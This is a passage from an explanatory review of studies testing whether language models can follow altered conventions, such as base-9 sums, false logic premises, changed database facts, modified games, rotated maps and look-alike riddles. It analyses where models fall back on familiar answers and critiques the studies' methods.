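The types of wrong answer are more informative than the totals. O'Brien and colleagues separated answers that were correct under ordinary arithmetic from answers that were wrong under both the ordinary and the new rules. The first type suggests that the model defaulted to ordinary arithmetic, and the second suggests that it applied the new rule incorrectly. When Qwen2.5 72B had to work out the rule from examples, its main problem at first was defaulting to ordinary arithmetic. With more examples, it gave fewer ordinary answers but more that were wrong under both sets of rules.

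This model did well on rules that need one small adjustment at the end, such as adding a constant or changing the sign. It had much more trouble with rules that swap or reverse digits, and often gave the ordinary answer even after 512 examples. Those rules require a model to change the numbers, calculate, and then change the result. The extra steps make the task harder, but they don't explain why the errors so often matched ordinary arithmetic exactly.

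Extra training on ordinary maths didn't help with altered maths. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while a version specialised in maths scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the examples. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the general version on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth. This did not teach it a general skill of picking up new rules, since its accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the ninth rule was to change the sign but fell by 25.5 points when it was to swap two digits.

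### Arguments with false premises

Facts can act as conventions too, because most questions rely on the world being as we know it. Logic problems are a good place to change facts, since an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. For example, if all birds are mammals and sparrows are birds, then sparrows are mammals.

Wu and colleagues took problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles in everyday language, and rewrote the premises by hand to contradict common sense. The model had to say whether a conclusion followed from the premises. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% with the original premises to 82.7% with the rewritten ones, a difference of 13 mistakes on 81 problems. For the comprehension check, the researchers showed the model an original premise beside its rewritten version and asked which one was true.

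Both versions require the same logical steps, but the originals may be easier. When the premises are true, any conclusion that follows from them is also true, so a model can often get the right answer by checking whether the conclusion is true in the real world. That shortcut is unreliable when the premises are false. Some of GPT-4's 98.8% may therefore have come from knowledge rather than logic, and the rewritten score is probably the better measure of how well it could reason from the premises it was given.

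### A football database with the facts changed

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested newer models on changed facts in tables. This is useful because people increasingly ask language models about data that may be private, recently updated or deliberately hypothetical. They made a second version of a real football database, changing facts such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums, and players' birthplaces and heights. They kept the changes consistent, so that a country's name still matched its code, and left records of transfers and match events unchanged.

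They wrote 214 questions and asked each one about both databases. First-level questions require finding one row and reading a value from it. Second-level questions require following a link, for example from a player to his country and then to a fact about that country. Third-level questions require first working out which rows matter, perhaps by finding a player's latest transfer before a certain date, and then reading or comparing values across tables. Models were told in the prompt to use only the tables provided. They were not told that some facts in the tables were false, nor were they asked to reason step by step.

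The table gives the accuracy of the four models with the best overall scores, with the real facts first and the changed facts second.

| Model | One row | Linked tables | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 / 100 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.7 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 72.2 | 59.5 / 44.6 |

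All four models could read a false fact from a table almost perfectly. GPT-5.4 mini had no gap at the first level, but a gap of 10.1 points at the second and 18.9 at the third. Testing only single values would have suggested that it always followed the table. Comprehension checks could have the same weakness, because they are usually short questions.

### Losing a changed fact along the way

Rare slips could produce this pattern, as they could in the ThonPy programs. A model that keeps to a changed fact 97% of the time will usually make few or no errors on single look-ups, but it will slip in about a quarter of attempts at a problem that relies on changed facts nine times. GPT-5.4 mini answered about a quarter fewer third-level questions correctly with the changed facts than with the real ones. Nobody counted how often those questions relied on a changed fact, so the calculation shows only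 that rare slips could explain the drop.

Of the ten models Wang and Liu tested, GPT-5.4 mini was the only one whose gap grew at each level. For six of the others, the gap was largest at the second level. Wang and Liu point out that weaker models get many third-level questions wrong even with the real facts, so their accuracy has less room to fall. That can't be the whole reason, because most models also lost a smaller proportion of their correct answers at the third level than at the second. Another possible reason is that third-level questions depend heavily on transfer dates and other records that the researchers had not changed. If so, the size of the gap depends less on the number of steps than on how many of them rely on a changed fact.

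A model might also lose points on the changed database for reasons unrelated to remembered facts. Wang and Liu read the explanations that models gave when their answers changed, and found that many relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table. They don't report how many. A stricter test would be to pose the questions without any tables, to find out which facts each model had already learned, and then check whether its wrong answers matched the real database. Wang and Liu plan to do both in future work.

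## Do models follow changed rules in games and familiar puzzles?

Games have written rules, so researchers can state a change exactly and check whether a player follows it. Wu and colleagues did this with chess and the card game SET, and ran a similar test with compass directions. They described the change in the prompt for all three tasks. The table shows GPT-4's scores with step-by-step prompting.

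| Task | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 50 |
| Complete a SET, with one rule inverted | 100 | 61 | about 10 |
| Locate objects, with north and south swapped | 98 | 71 | about 17 |
| Locate objects, with the map turned by 180 degrees | 98 | 9 | about 17 |

In the altered chess task, the knights and bishops started on each other's squares but moved as usual. Players often begin by moving the knight on g1 to f3. This is illegal after the swap, because White's knights start on c1 and f1 and neither can reach f3 in one move. On the altered board, GPT-4 did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A score near 50% could come from guesses or from a mixture of right answers and answers for the normal board.

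SET cards vary in the number, shape, colour and shading of their symbols, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a SET if each feature is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. GPT-4 had to find the card on a twelve-card board that completed a SET with two given cards. The altered version inverted the rule for number only, so exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number of symbols. Two cards with one symbol each normally need a third card with one symbol, but under the altered rule they need a third card with two or three symbols.

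The altered game is slightly harder. Normally, exactly one card in the pack completes any pair. The altered rule always allows two numbers, so two cards complete each pair. But GPT-4 never failed the normal version, and looking for a second possible card seems too small a difficulty to explain a 39-point drop.

### Turning the map around

In the directions task, GPT-4 had to give coordinates for three objects in a room. The usual version used the convention of image software, where the vertical coordinate increases downwards, so north is (0, −1) and south is (0, 1). Swapping north and south gives the layout of ordinary graph paper, and GPT-4 still got 71 of 100 rooms right. Turning the map by 180 degrees swaps east and west as well. GPT-4 then got nine rooms right, fewer than we would expect from guessing, so it was probably making a consistent mistake.

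The scoring was also strict, because a room counted as correct only if all three objects were in the right place. The objects always lay in three different directions, so at least one was to the east or west. A model that swapped north and south but not east and west would have scored zero despite following half of the instruction.

PaLM-2 scored lower than GPT-4 on the usual map, but its score hardly fell when the map was rotated 180 degrees, and it rose when only north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models had seen different maps in training, or that stronger models rely more on what they have learned, as McKenzie and colleagues found with redefined symbols. A small gap is therefore not always a good sign, because a model that doesn't rely much on the usual convention will lose little accuracy when it changes. Some of GPT-4's large gap reflects how well it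 knew the usual map.

The music and drawing tasks gave similar results. When Wu and colleagues retuned one or two guitar strings, GPT-4 generally became worse at placing chords as the tuning moved further from standard. They also asked for particular notes of well-known tunes in a new key, such as the fifth note of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", which is A in C major but B in D major. In the drawing task, models wrote code to draw objects upside down or on their side, without using a ready-made rotation command. GPT-4 moved the test line at the top of the picture correctly, but it drew a house and a penguin upright, and its cake and unicorn were barely recognisable. With GPT-3.5, the share of programs with valid syntax fell from 99% for upright objects to 62% for upside-down ones, although the programming language had not changed.

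### A shootout in which misses score

In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much simpler game, a football shootout in which two teams take five shots each. They wrote short commentaries on the shootout and asked 14 models who had won. The prompt stated the rules and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered 100 questions under each set of rules. The table gives average accuracy for five cheap models, seven more expensive ones, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra.

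| Rules | Cheap (%) | Expensive (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 98.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| Goals earn ice cream instead of points | 98.8 | 95.0 | 100 |
| The lowest score wins | 99.2 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Misses score instead of goals | 95.6 | 84.6 | 100 |
| Misses score, and teams shoot the net at the ball | 96.4 | 83.1 | 100 |

Replacing points with ice cream did not hurt performance, presumably because the model still only had to count. Making misses score gives a model more chances to apply the usual rule by habit than making the lowest score win, because it changes how the model must treat all ten shots instead of reversing the result once at the end. Most of the models without special reasoning training did worse when misses scored than when the lowest score won. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, getting 100% when misses scored but 78% when the lowest score won.

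Gemma 2 27B, a small open model from Google, fell from 81% under the usual rules to 48% when misses scored. The "expensive" models were those that cost more to use, and several were old or specialised, so their lower average doesn't mean better models are worse at following changed rules.

Average accuracy was lower when models were given solved examples, even under the usual rules, where it fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. This comparison can't show that examples are harmful, because Albright and colleagues drew both the examples and the test questions in this condition from the half of the questions that models had found hardest.

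This announced change caused no gap for the two reasoning models. But the game is so easy that a perfect score is weak evidence of how they would do on Wu and colleagues' chess or map tasks, which Albright and colleagues did not repeat.

### A dilemma that is no longer a dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns more by defecting, no matter what the other does. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) pairs it with a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is the best choice. The table shows what "you" would earn.

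| Your choice and the other player's | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 10 |
| You cooperate, they defect | 2 | 3 |
| You defect, they cooperate | 10 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 10 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 3 instead of 2 against a defector. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more than defecting by the same margins. Both prompts use the letters C and D and almost the same sentences, so a model that has learned "defect" as the textbook answer could give it without comparing the payoffs.

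A researcher needs both games to tell whether a model uses the payoffs. A model that always defects will choose correctly in the Dilemma, and one that always cooperates, perhaps because its developers trained it to be agreeable, will choose correctly in the Delight. Only a model that defects in the Dilemma and cooperates in the Delight gives evidence of having used the payoffs.

The names of the options can also affect which one a model chooses. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the usual names in Rock-Paper-Scissors because earlier work had found that models might favour some of them. A study that changes the names and the payoffs together can't show which change affected the model.

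The changes in these games fall between announced and unannounced. The prompt gives every payoff, so a careful reader has all the information needed, but it includes no warning that the familiar answer no longer applies. Altered riddles work the same way.

### Six eggs and five people

In a popular riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, but one egg is still in the basket. The answer is that the last person took the basket with the egg inside. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the six people to five, so one egg is left over and there is no trick.

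The familiar answer is that the last person took the basket with their egg still inside. If a model gives this answer to the changed question, its explanation doesn't fit the numbers. After four people have each taken an egg, two remain, so the basket would contain two eggs when the fifth person took it.

Fascendini and colleagues made 30 such pairs, each with a riddle from the internet and a look-alike that needs only a literal answer. They gave each of nine models both versions ten times and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested how well the models remembered the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue it word for word.

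| Model | Genuine riddles correct (%) | Look-alikes correct (%) | Riddles continued almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
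| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the look-alikes. They used inventive reasoning, meaning wordplay or some other non-literal reading, on 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the look-alikes. So they responded to the change, but often not enough. Inventive reasoning caused 90.8% of their errors on the look-alikes.

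Inventive reasoning was sometimes right, though. In one original puzzle, a cowboy leaves town on Sunday, which is the name of his horse. In the look-alike, he rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. The researchers also accepted the horse's name as an answer to the look-alike, provided that he left on the day Monday, because nothing in the question rules it out. They had originally planned to accept only the intended answers, and the models also did worse on look-alikes under that stricter scoring.

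The better a model could continue a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it solved 86% of the altered ones, compared with 34.6% for Opus.

### Did people do better?

Fascendini and colleagues gave the same questions to 100 adults at Princeton University. Each person answered three genuine riddles and three look-alikes on paper, with no time limit. The participants got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right, almost the reverse of the models' results. They used inventive reasoning on 63.3% of the genuine riddles but 11.6% of the look-alikes.

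The researchers conclude that people choose a strategy based on what a problem requires, while models respond more to how it looks. The human results do show that the look-alikes' wording doesn't make everyone search for a trick. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers excluded answers from people who said they already knew the riddle. The models had evidently seen many of the riddles before. The remaining people mostly had not, as their 50.5% score on the originals suggests, so they usually had no memorised answer to resist.

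A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles well. They might also answer that the last person took the basket, especially if they were in a hurry. This hasn't been tested, so the study shows that familiar riddles mislead models, but not that people familiar with them would do better.

### When longer reasoning returns to the old puzzle

Fascendini and colleagues report that none of their models used a thinking mode, so more time to reason might have helped. But Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that more reasoning can make models do worse. They wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have trivial solutions. In one famous puzzle, a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can fit in another guest if every guest moves along by one room. In the altered version, an infinite car park is only partly full, so the new car can take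 an empty space.

As with the altered chameleon puzzle described earlier, extra difficulty can't explain the failures, because the changes make the puzzles easier. The table compares four models with thinking mode off and on. The middle column gives the percentage of attempts in which the model appeared to take in the puzzle's conditions.

| Model | Took in the conditions, off / on (%) | Correct, off / on (%) |
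|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 / 96.3 | 67.7 / 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 / 97.4 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 / 79.7 | 73.3 / 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 / 94.1 | 65.9 / 65.6 |

Thinking mode made the two Qwen models more likely to take in the conditions but much less likely to answer correctly. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well with and without it, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38.4%, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary model it was built from. The 80 puzzles cover only ten basic ideas, so the results may depend heavily on a few famous original puzzles.

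The test of whether a model "took in the conditions" is generous. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and checked whether any step resembled the correct solution, so a model that mentioned the right reading and then dismissed it would still pass. For example, in an altered version of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One reasoning model considered this reading but rejected it as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and returned to the usual growing sequence.

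Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a question:

- **Interpretation overload:** the model considers several readings of a plain statement and drifts away from the obvious one.
- **Input distrust:** the model decides that the question contains a typing or translation error and dismisses the condition.
- **Partial instruction attention:** the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

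To follow this drift, the researchers converted each paragraph of a model's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared it with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. The "contamination ratio" is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(r^i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r^i, r_{\text{mod}})\big]$$

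Here $p$ is the number of paragraphs, $r^i$ is the $i$th paragraph, and the cosine measures similarity. Accuracy stayed about the same until the ratio reached roughly 40%, then fell sharply. In attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the reasoning gradually became more like the original solution. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since an attempt that ends with the old answer will usually contain the old solution. Still, the pattern fits the explanation that the model starts with the altered question and gradually returns to the familiar one.

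### Problems with the altered maths questions

The same study includes 84 altered problems from maths competitions and a standard maths test. Qwen3-32B again did worse with thinking on, and its score on the competition problems fell from 43.4% to 29.6%. But these results are less reliable than the puzzle results because some of the answer keys are wrong.

Jang and colleagues print six of the altered maths problems as samples, and two have incorrect answers. One asks for every real $x$ that satisfies

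$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1}=2$$

The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another sample asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction built from the digits 1 to 9, six of which must be consecutive. The key gives 1/36, but

$$\frac{1\times5\times6-2\times3\times4}{7\times8\times9}=\frac{6}{504}=\frac{1}{84}$$

which is smaller. A model that solved either problem correctly would lose the point. Careful reasoning could therefore lower a model's score, so the apparent harm from thinking may be partly a fault of the test. More reasoning also helped OpenAI's o4-mini, whose accuracy on the altered standard-test problems rose from 26.5% at its lowest effort setting to 38.5% at its highest.

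### Did the model think the user had made a mistake?

If a friend asked you how one egg can be left when five people each take one from a basket of six, you might assume they had misremembered the riddle and give the usual answer. A model that does the same may also be correcting an apparent mistake, which is often helpful.

The wording of some look-alikes makes this more plausible. In one, the question "How is that possible?" is about a boat that is filled with people and has more than one person on board. That is obviously possible, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the question contains a mistake.

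Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that expecting a trick is rational if riddle-like questions nearly always contain one. They reply that the model still failed to check whether this question needs a trick. That reply works if the model responded only to the question's form, but not if it detected the change and treated it as a mistake, because then it did check.

The models rarely mentioned the slip or answered both versions, though we might expect such a model to do one or the other. Only 87 of the 5,400 responses were missing or too mixed for the researchers to classify. But the prompt allowed only one definitive answer and one sentence of explanation, which left little room to query the question.

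The written reasoning that Jang and colleagues collected is more direct evidence that models sometimes show input distrust, meaning they assume the prompt contains a slip. In some cases, that assumption is unreasonable. One prompt stated that the question was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model treated this statement as a typo. A person is unlikely to type such a sentence by accident, or to write "permanently infertile" when they meant to ask about breeding rabbits. In these cases, assuming a mistake seems to have been a way to justify returning to a puzzle the model knew.

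Like Yan and colleagues, Jang and colleagues tried telling a model that the questions contained no mistakes. They tested three such notices on Qwen3-32B with the altered maths problems.

| Problems | Original (%) | Altered, no notice (%) | Altered, with a notice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 72.8 | 29.6 | 36.0 to 42.7 |
| Standard test | 85.5 | 30.6 | 32.0 to 40.5 |

Even the best notice closed less than a third of the gap on the competition problems and less than a fifth on the standard test, though no notice could have closed either gap completely because of the wrong answer keys. Yan and colleagues' notice recovered only about 5 of 52 points. Suspected slips therefore seem to explain some of these failures, but probably not most of them. This estimate assumes that models believe the notice, and a model that can dismiss a sentence about the Tower of Hanoi might dismiss the notice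 too.

The memory results don't separate the two explanations. A model that has memorized the egg riddle is more likely to repeat the riddle's answer automatically, but it is also more likely to treat the unusual "five" as a likely mistake. Both would lower its score on the look-alike.

Questions with no famous original are more useful here because they give the model no familiar wording to restore. One question in *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. The car has to get there, so the answer is to drive, but models often recommend walking because the distance is short. Eight models averaged 40% on the five questions of this type, though the set is small and has no formal human baseline. Still, the question contains nothing that looks like a mistake, so a model that recommends walking is following a habit that usually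 gives good advice, rather than correcting the question.

Models can also fail after being told about a change, which rules out a slip as the explanation. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 that the map was different, and it still got 91 of 100 rooms wrong when the map was rotated by 180 degrees. The evidence is less clear for newer models. DeepSeek R1 solved only about half of Jang and colleagues' simplified puzzles without being told how they differed from the famous ones. A later version of R1 made no mistakes in the shootout, where the prompt stated the new rules. Announcing the change may explain the difference, but counting shots is also much simpler than recognising that a famous puzzle no longer has its trick.

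A direct test would give the same models the same altered puzzles with and without a sentence explaining what had changed. For the egg riddle, the sentence could explain that this is not the usual version, because only five people take an egg. If a model then answered correctly, it could already do the subtraction and had either missed the change or treated it as a mistake in the puzzle. If it still answered that the last person took the basket, a suspected mistake in the puzzle would be an unlikely explanation for the error.

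## Is the altered task simply harder?

Removing the trick from a riddle makes it easier, so extra difficulty can't explain why a model then fails it. But difficulty could explain some failures under most other changes of convention. Base-9 sums, ThonPy programs and questions about retuned guitars may all be harder than their familiar versions, and any solver makes more mistakes on harder problems.

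Wu and colleagues treat a gap between a model's performance on the default and altered versions of a task as evidence that some of its success depends on the usual conditions, but only if the model understands the change and both versions are similarly hard. They use the comprehension check to test whether the model understands the change. They also tried to choose changes that kept the difficulty the same, but they concede that this wasn't always possible and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

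A task can be harder for everyone, because it takes more steps or more information, or harder only for someone used to another version, as driving on the left is for a French driver. Only the first kind of difficulty would undermine the argument, since the second is roughly what the argument is meant to show.

### Are sums in other bases harder for everyone?

GPT-4 did far worse in both base 9 and base 11 than in base 10, which can't be explained by a kind of difficulty that steadily rises or falls with the size of the base. One could argue, as Wu and colleagues point out, that base 11 is harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit, or that base 9 is harder because its sums are slightly longer on average. But if extra digits make a base harder, base 9 should be easier than base 10, and if longer sums do, base 11 should be easier.

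However, the choice of sums did make the altered versions harder. The researchers kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. This removed every base-9 sum without a carry, because two numbers whose columns all total 8 or less have the same sum in both bases. The researchers did not filter the base-10 sums, and about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 need no carry.

The filter explains at most about a quarter of the gap. Without it, about a quarter of the base-9 sums would also have needed no carry. If GPT-4 had got all of those right and, as in the test, 38.6% of the rest, it would have scored about 54%. The gap would then have been about 45 points instead of 60.

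The logic problems had a more serious mismatch. Wu and colleagues picked the 81 problems in which GPT-4 believed every premise and its belief about the conclusion matched the correct answer. GPT-4 could therefore have answered every original problem correctly by relying on what it already believed about the conclusion.

### Taking a detour through the familiar version

A model might handle base 9 by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the total back. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of these three stages works 90% of the time. The model then gets the right answer with probability

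$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$$

The same model would score 90% in base 10, where it needs only the middle stage. The gap would be 17 points even though the model had memorised no sums.

GPT-4's gap was much larger than that, but converting to base 10 and back could still produce it. If GPT-4 worked this way and added as well as its 98.2% in base 10 suggests, its score of 38.6% in base 9 would mean that conversions went wrong in about six sums out of ten. Each sum needs three conversions, one for each of the two numbers being added and one for the answer, so an error in about one in four conversions would be enough. The experiment did not measure how accurately GPT-4 converts between bases.

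Wu and colleagues discuss the problem using their task on notes from well-known tunes. A model could store "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" as positions in a scale (first, first, fifth, fifth) and read those positions off in any key, so all keys should be about equally hard. The model could instead recall the note in C major, the usual key, and shift it to the new key, as musicians often do. The altered task would then be the original task plus an extra step, which could account for the lower scores.

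They reply that the models could use either method and that the prompt recommended neither. A model that needs the detour may therefore know the tune mainly in its usual key. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the model also has a general skill. A pianist who transposes in her head depends on the usual key too, and she can still transpose.

The comprehension check gives a rough idea of how much the extra step should lower the score. Working step by step, GPT-4 named 64% of the notes correctly in C major and 45% in the other keys. In the check, GPT-4 had to name a given note of the new key's scale, and it got 94% of those questions right. If it had identified each note's position as often as it named the note in C major, and then made errors only at the rate the check suggests, it would have scored about 61% in the other keys. Difficulty with the scales therefore seems to explain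 only part of the drop. But the C major figure comes from only 56 questions about eight tunes, so the estimate is imprecise.

Six of the 20 new keys, including B-sharp major, were also very awkward. They need double sharps or double flats, and composers almost never write in them. But the check covered those keys too, so GPT-4 could evidently name most of their notes.

### Does it matter more that a convention is common or that it is close?

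Comparing two altered versions with each other avoids some of these problems, because neither has the advantage of being the default. Wu and colleagues look at how common each altered version is and how close it is to the usual one.

In arithmetic, how common a base is mattered more than how close it is to 10. With minor exceptions, the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but less common. If difficulty depended on the number of digit sums to learn, base 16 would be the hardest of the four, since it has 256 and base 9 has only 81. However, base 16's advantage had disappeared by four-digit sums.

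The results for guitar tunings are more mixed. The model had to give the finger positions for 120 chords in each tuning, and the table shows how often GPT-4 was right.

| Tuning, lowest string first | Change from standard | Without steps (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E A D G B E | None | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| D A D G B E (drop-D) | One string, one note | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| E B D G B E | One string, one note | 18.3 | 24.2 |
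| F A D G B E | One string, one note | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| E C D G B E | One string, two notes | 7.5 | 14.2 |
| E C F G B E | Two strings | 1.7 | 10.0 |

Accuracy mostly fell as the tuning moved away from standard. Among the altered tunings, GPT-4 scored highest with drop-D, the only popular one. Raising the lowest string to F is a smaller change in pitch than lowering it to D, yet GPT-4 scored only about half as well with it. But when GPT-4 worked step by step, its accuracy with drop-D was only slightly higher than with the second string raised to B, which is not a popular tuning. The ukulele results fit the pattern even less well. When GPT-4 worked step by step, its lowest ukulele score (2.8%) came with one string lowered by one note, and it scored higher (10.2%) with two strings changed.

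A tuning's closeness to standard is hard to interpret, because a more distant tuning may also take more work. If a model starts from the standard chord shape and corrects it, each retuned string needs another correction. Lower scores on more distant tunings could then reflect dependence on the standard shapes, the number of corrections, or both.

The fairest comparison in the study is probably between two maps in the compass task, one with north and south swapped and the other with east and west swapped. Each map changes two of the four directions, so the two are equally complicated and equally close to the usual map. But the north-south swap produces the graph-paper layout, which popular plotting software also uses, while the east-west swap produces a layout that is rarely used. GPT-4 got 71 of 100 rooms right with north and south swapped, but only 23 with east and west swapped. It stated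 the new directions correctly every time on both maps.

There is no obvious explanation besides familiarity for a 48-point difference between two such similar tasks. GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 also did better with the north-south swap, by 30 and 15 points, but Claude did 21 points better with the east-west swap. Its training data may have been different, but this is a guess because its developer had not published the data.

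Closeness has an effect even on unaltered logic problems. Wu and colleagues asked the models whether they believed the premises and conclusions of 1,204 problems, and used the answers to predict which problems each model would solve. The models were right more often when they believed more of the premises, and when the correct answer agreed with their belief about the conclusion. Neither should matter to a model that relies only on logic. These are correlations, so the problems with less believable premises may also have had harder logic.

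### Why the two scores rise together

Scores on the usual and altered versions of a task tend to rise and fall together, which would not be expected if models merely recited the usual version. In the card game SET, GPT-4 scored 100% under the usual rules and 61% under altered ones when it had to find one card. Those scores fell to 24% and 6% when it had to find two cards, and to 15% and 3% when it had to find all three. Both scores also fell as sums got longer, and chords that were hard in standard tuning tended to be hard in other tunings. Models that did better on the usual version of a task generally did better on the altered version too, although GPT-4 was an exception on the compass task.

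Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some skill carries over. They add that ordinary tests are still worth running, because a good score on the default version is some indication of a good score on the altered one, but they warn that the correlations need not be causal.

That warning is important for SET, where much of the fall has a simpler cause. A model that has two of the cards must choose the third from the ten others on the board, while a model that has none must choose from 220 possible groups of three. The search grows by the same amount under both rules, so both scores would drop even if the model had learned the two rules separately. The correlation between models has a similar weakness, because a company that trains a stronger model may also give it more practice with rare conventions.

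Still, a model can use the search under either rule. This helps explain the researchers' conclusion that reasoning and reciting coexist. Most tasks have several parts, and a model may have learned some of them in a general form and others only for the usual case. For example, a model that has learned a general method for combining columns but only base-10 digit sums would score above chance in base 9 but well below its base-10 score, as GPT-4 did.

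### A near-copy that three models failed

A more recent study from the theory of computation shows how easy it is to mix up familiarity and difficulty. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, moves between states according to fixed rules, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The model receives a description of a set of strings, called a language, and has to design an automaton that accepts exactly those strings.

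One of the languages, a textbook example, consists of all strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. The researchers wrote a similar language whose strings must have a as the fourth-to-last letter and must never have "bb" before an a. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash all solved the textbook problem and failed the new one. Shelat and colleagues argue that the two require similar reasoning, so the models' success on the textbook problem looks like retrieval of a known pattern.

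The new problem is much bigger, though. An automaton for the textbook language only has to remember the last three letters, which takes $2^3 = 8$ states. The smallest correct automaton for the new language has 17. Thirteen keep track of recent letters before any "bb" appears, three handle strings that end in "bb" but might still qualify, and one handles strings that can no longer qualify. Each state has two outgoing transitions, so the model has to get 34 transitions right instead of 16, and the prompt required it to output only the finished automaton.

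As a rough guide, if every transition had the same independent chance of being right, a model that gets 85% of 8-state automata right would get about 71% of 17-state automata right. Size alone would lower accuracy, but it would not normally make all three models fail.

The wrong answers, which the study prints in full, are more revealing. Gemini's automaton accepts "aaa", which doesn't have a fourth-to-last letter. Tracing its transitions shows that, among strings that don't begin with "bb", it accepts exactly those whose third-to-last letter is a. In effect, Gemini solved the textbook problem and added a rule about the first two letters. Grok's automaton does check the fourth-to-last letter, but it also enforces the "bb" rule only at the start of a string, so it wrongly accepts "abba". GPT-5.1's automaton rejects "aaaa", which belongs to the new language, and doesn't resemble the textbook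 solution. Only Gemini's failure looks like a return to the familiar problem, and even that could include a miscount. Grok's looks more like trouble combining two conditions.

The wider results have the same weakness as the single example. On 90 problems found online or in textbooks, the models solved 84% to 90%. On 180 new problems, GPT-5.1 solved 21%, Gemini 29% and Grok 59%. But the researchers classed 41% of the new problems as hard, typically meaning that the smallest automaton had 13 or more states, and they give no difficulty ratings for the published problems. Their script also cut off responses at 4,000 tokens, which would lower scores most on problems that need large automata.

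Difficulty made a large difference among the new problems. Shelat and colleagues gave the models up to three increasingly explicit hints on the problems they had missed. With the hints, every model corrected all its failures on easy problems, but 39% to 54% of the failures on hard problems remained. None of these problems was familiar, so familiarity can't explain the difference between easy and hard ones. Comparing the published problems with new ones of the same size would have given much stronger evidence of memorisation.

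### Would people do any better?

Wu and colleagues expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if they were short of time, but not necessarily if they had time to think and revise. They borrow the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, what a person knows, and performance, what the person manages to do on a given occasion. Someone who understands carrying is competent to add in base 9, even if they make many mistakes in their first few attempts. The study tested no people, so their expectation is only a hypothesis.

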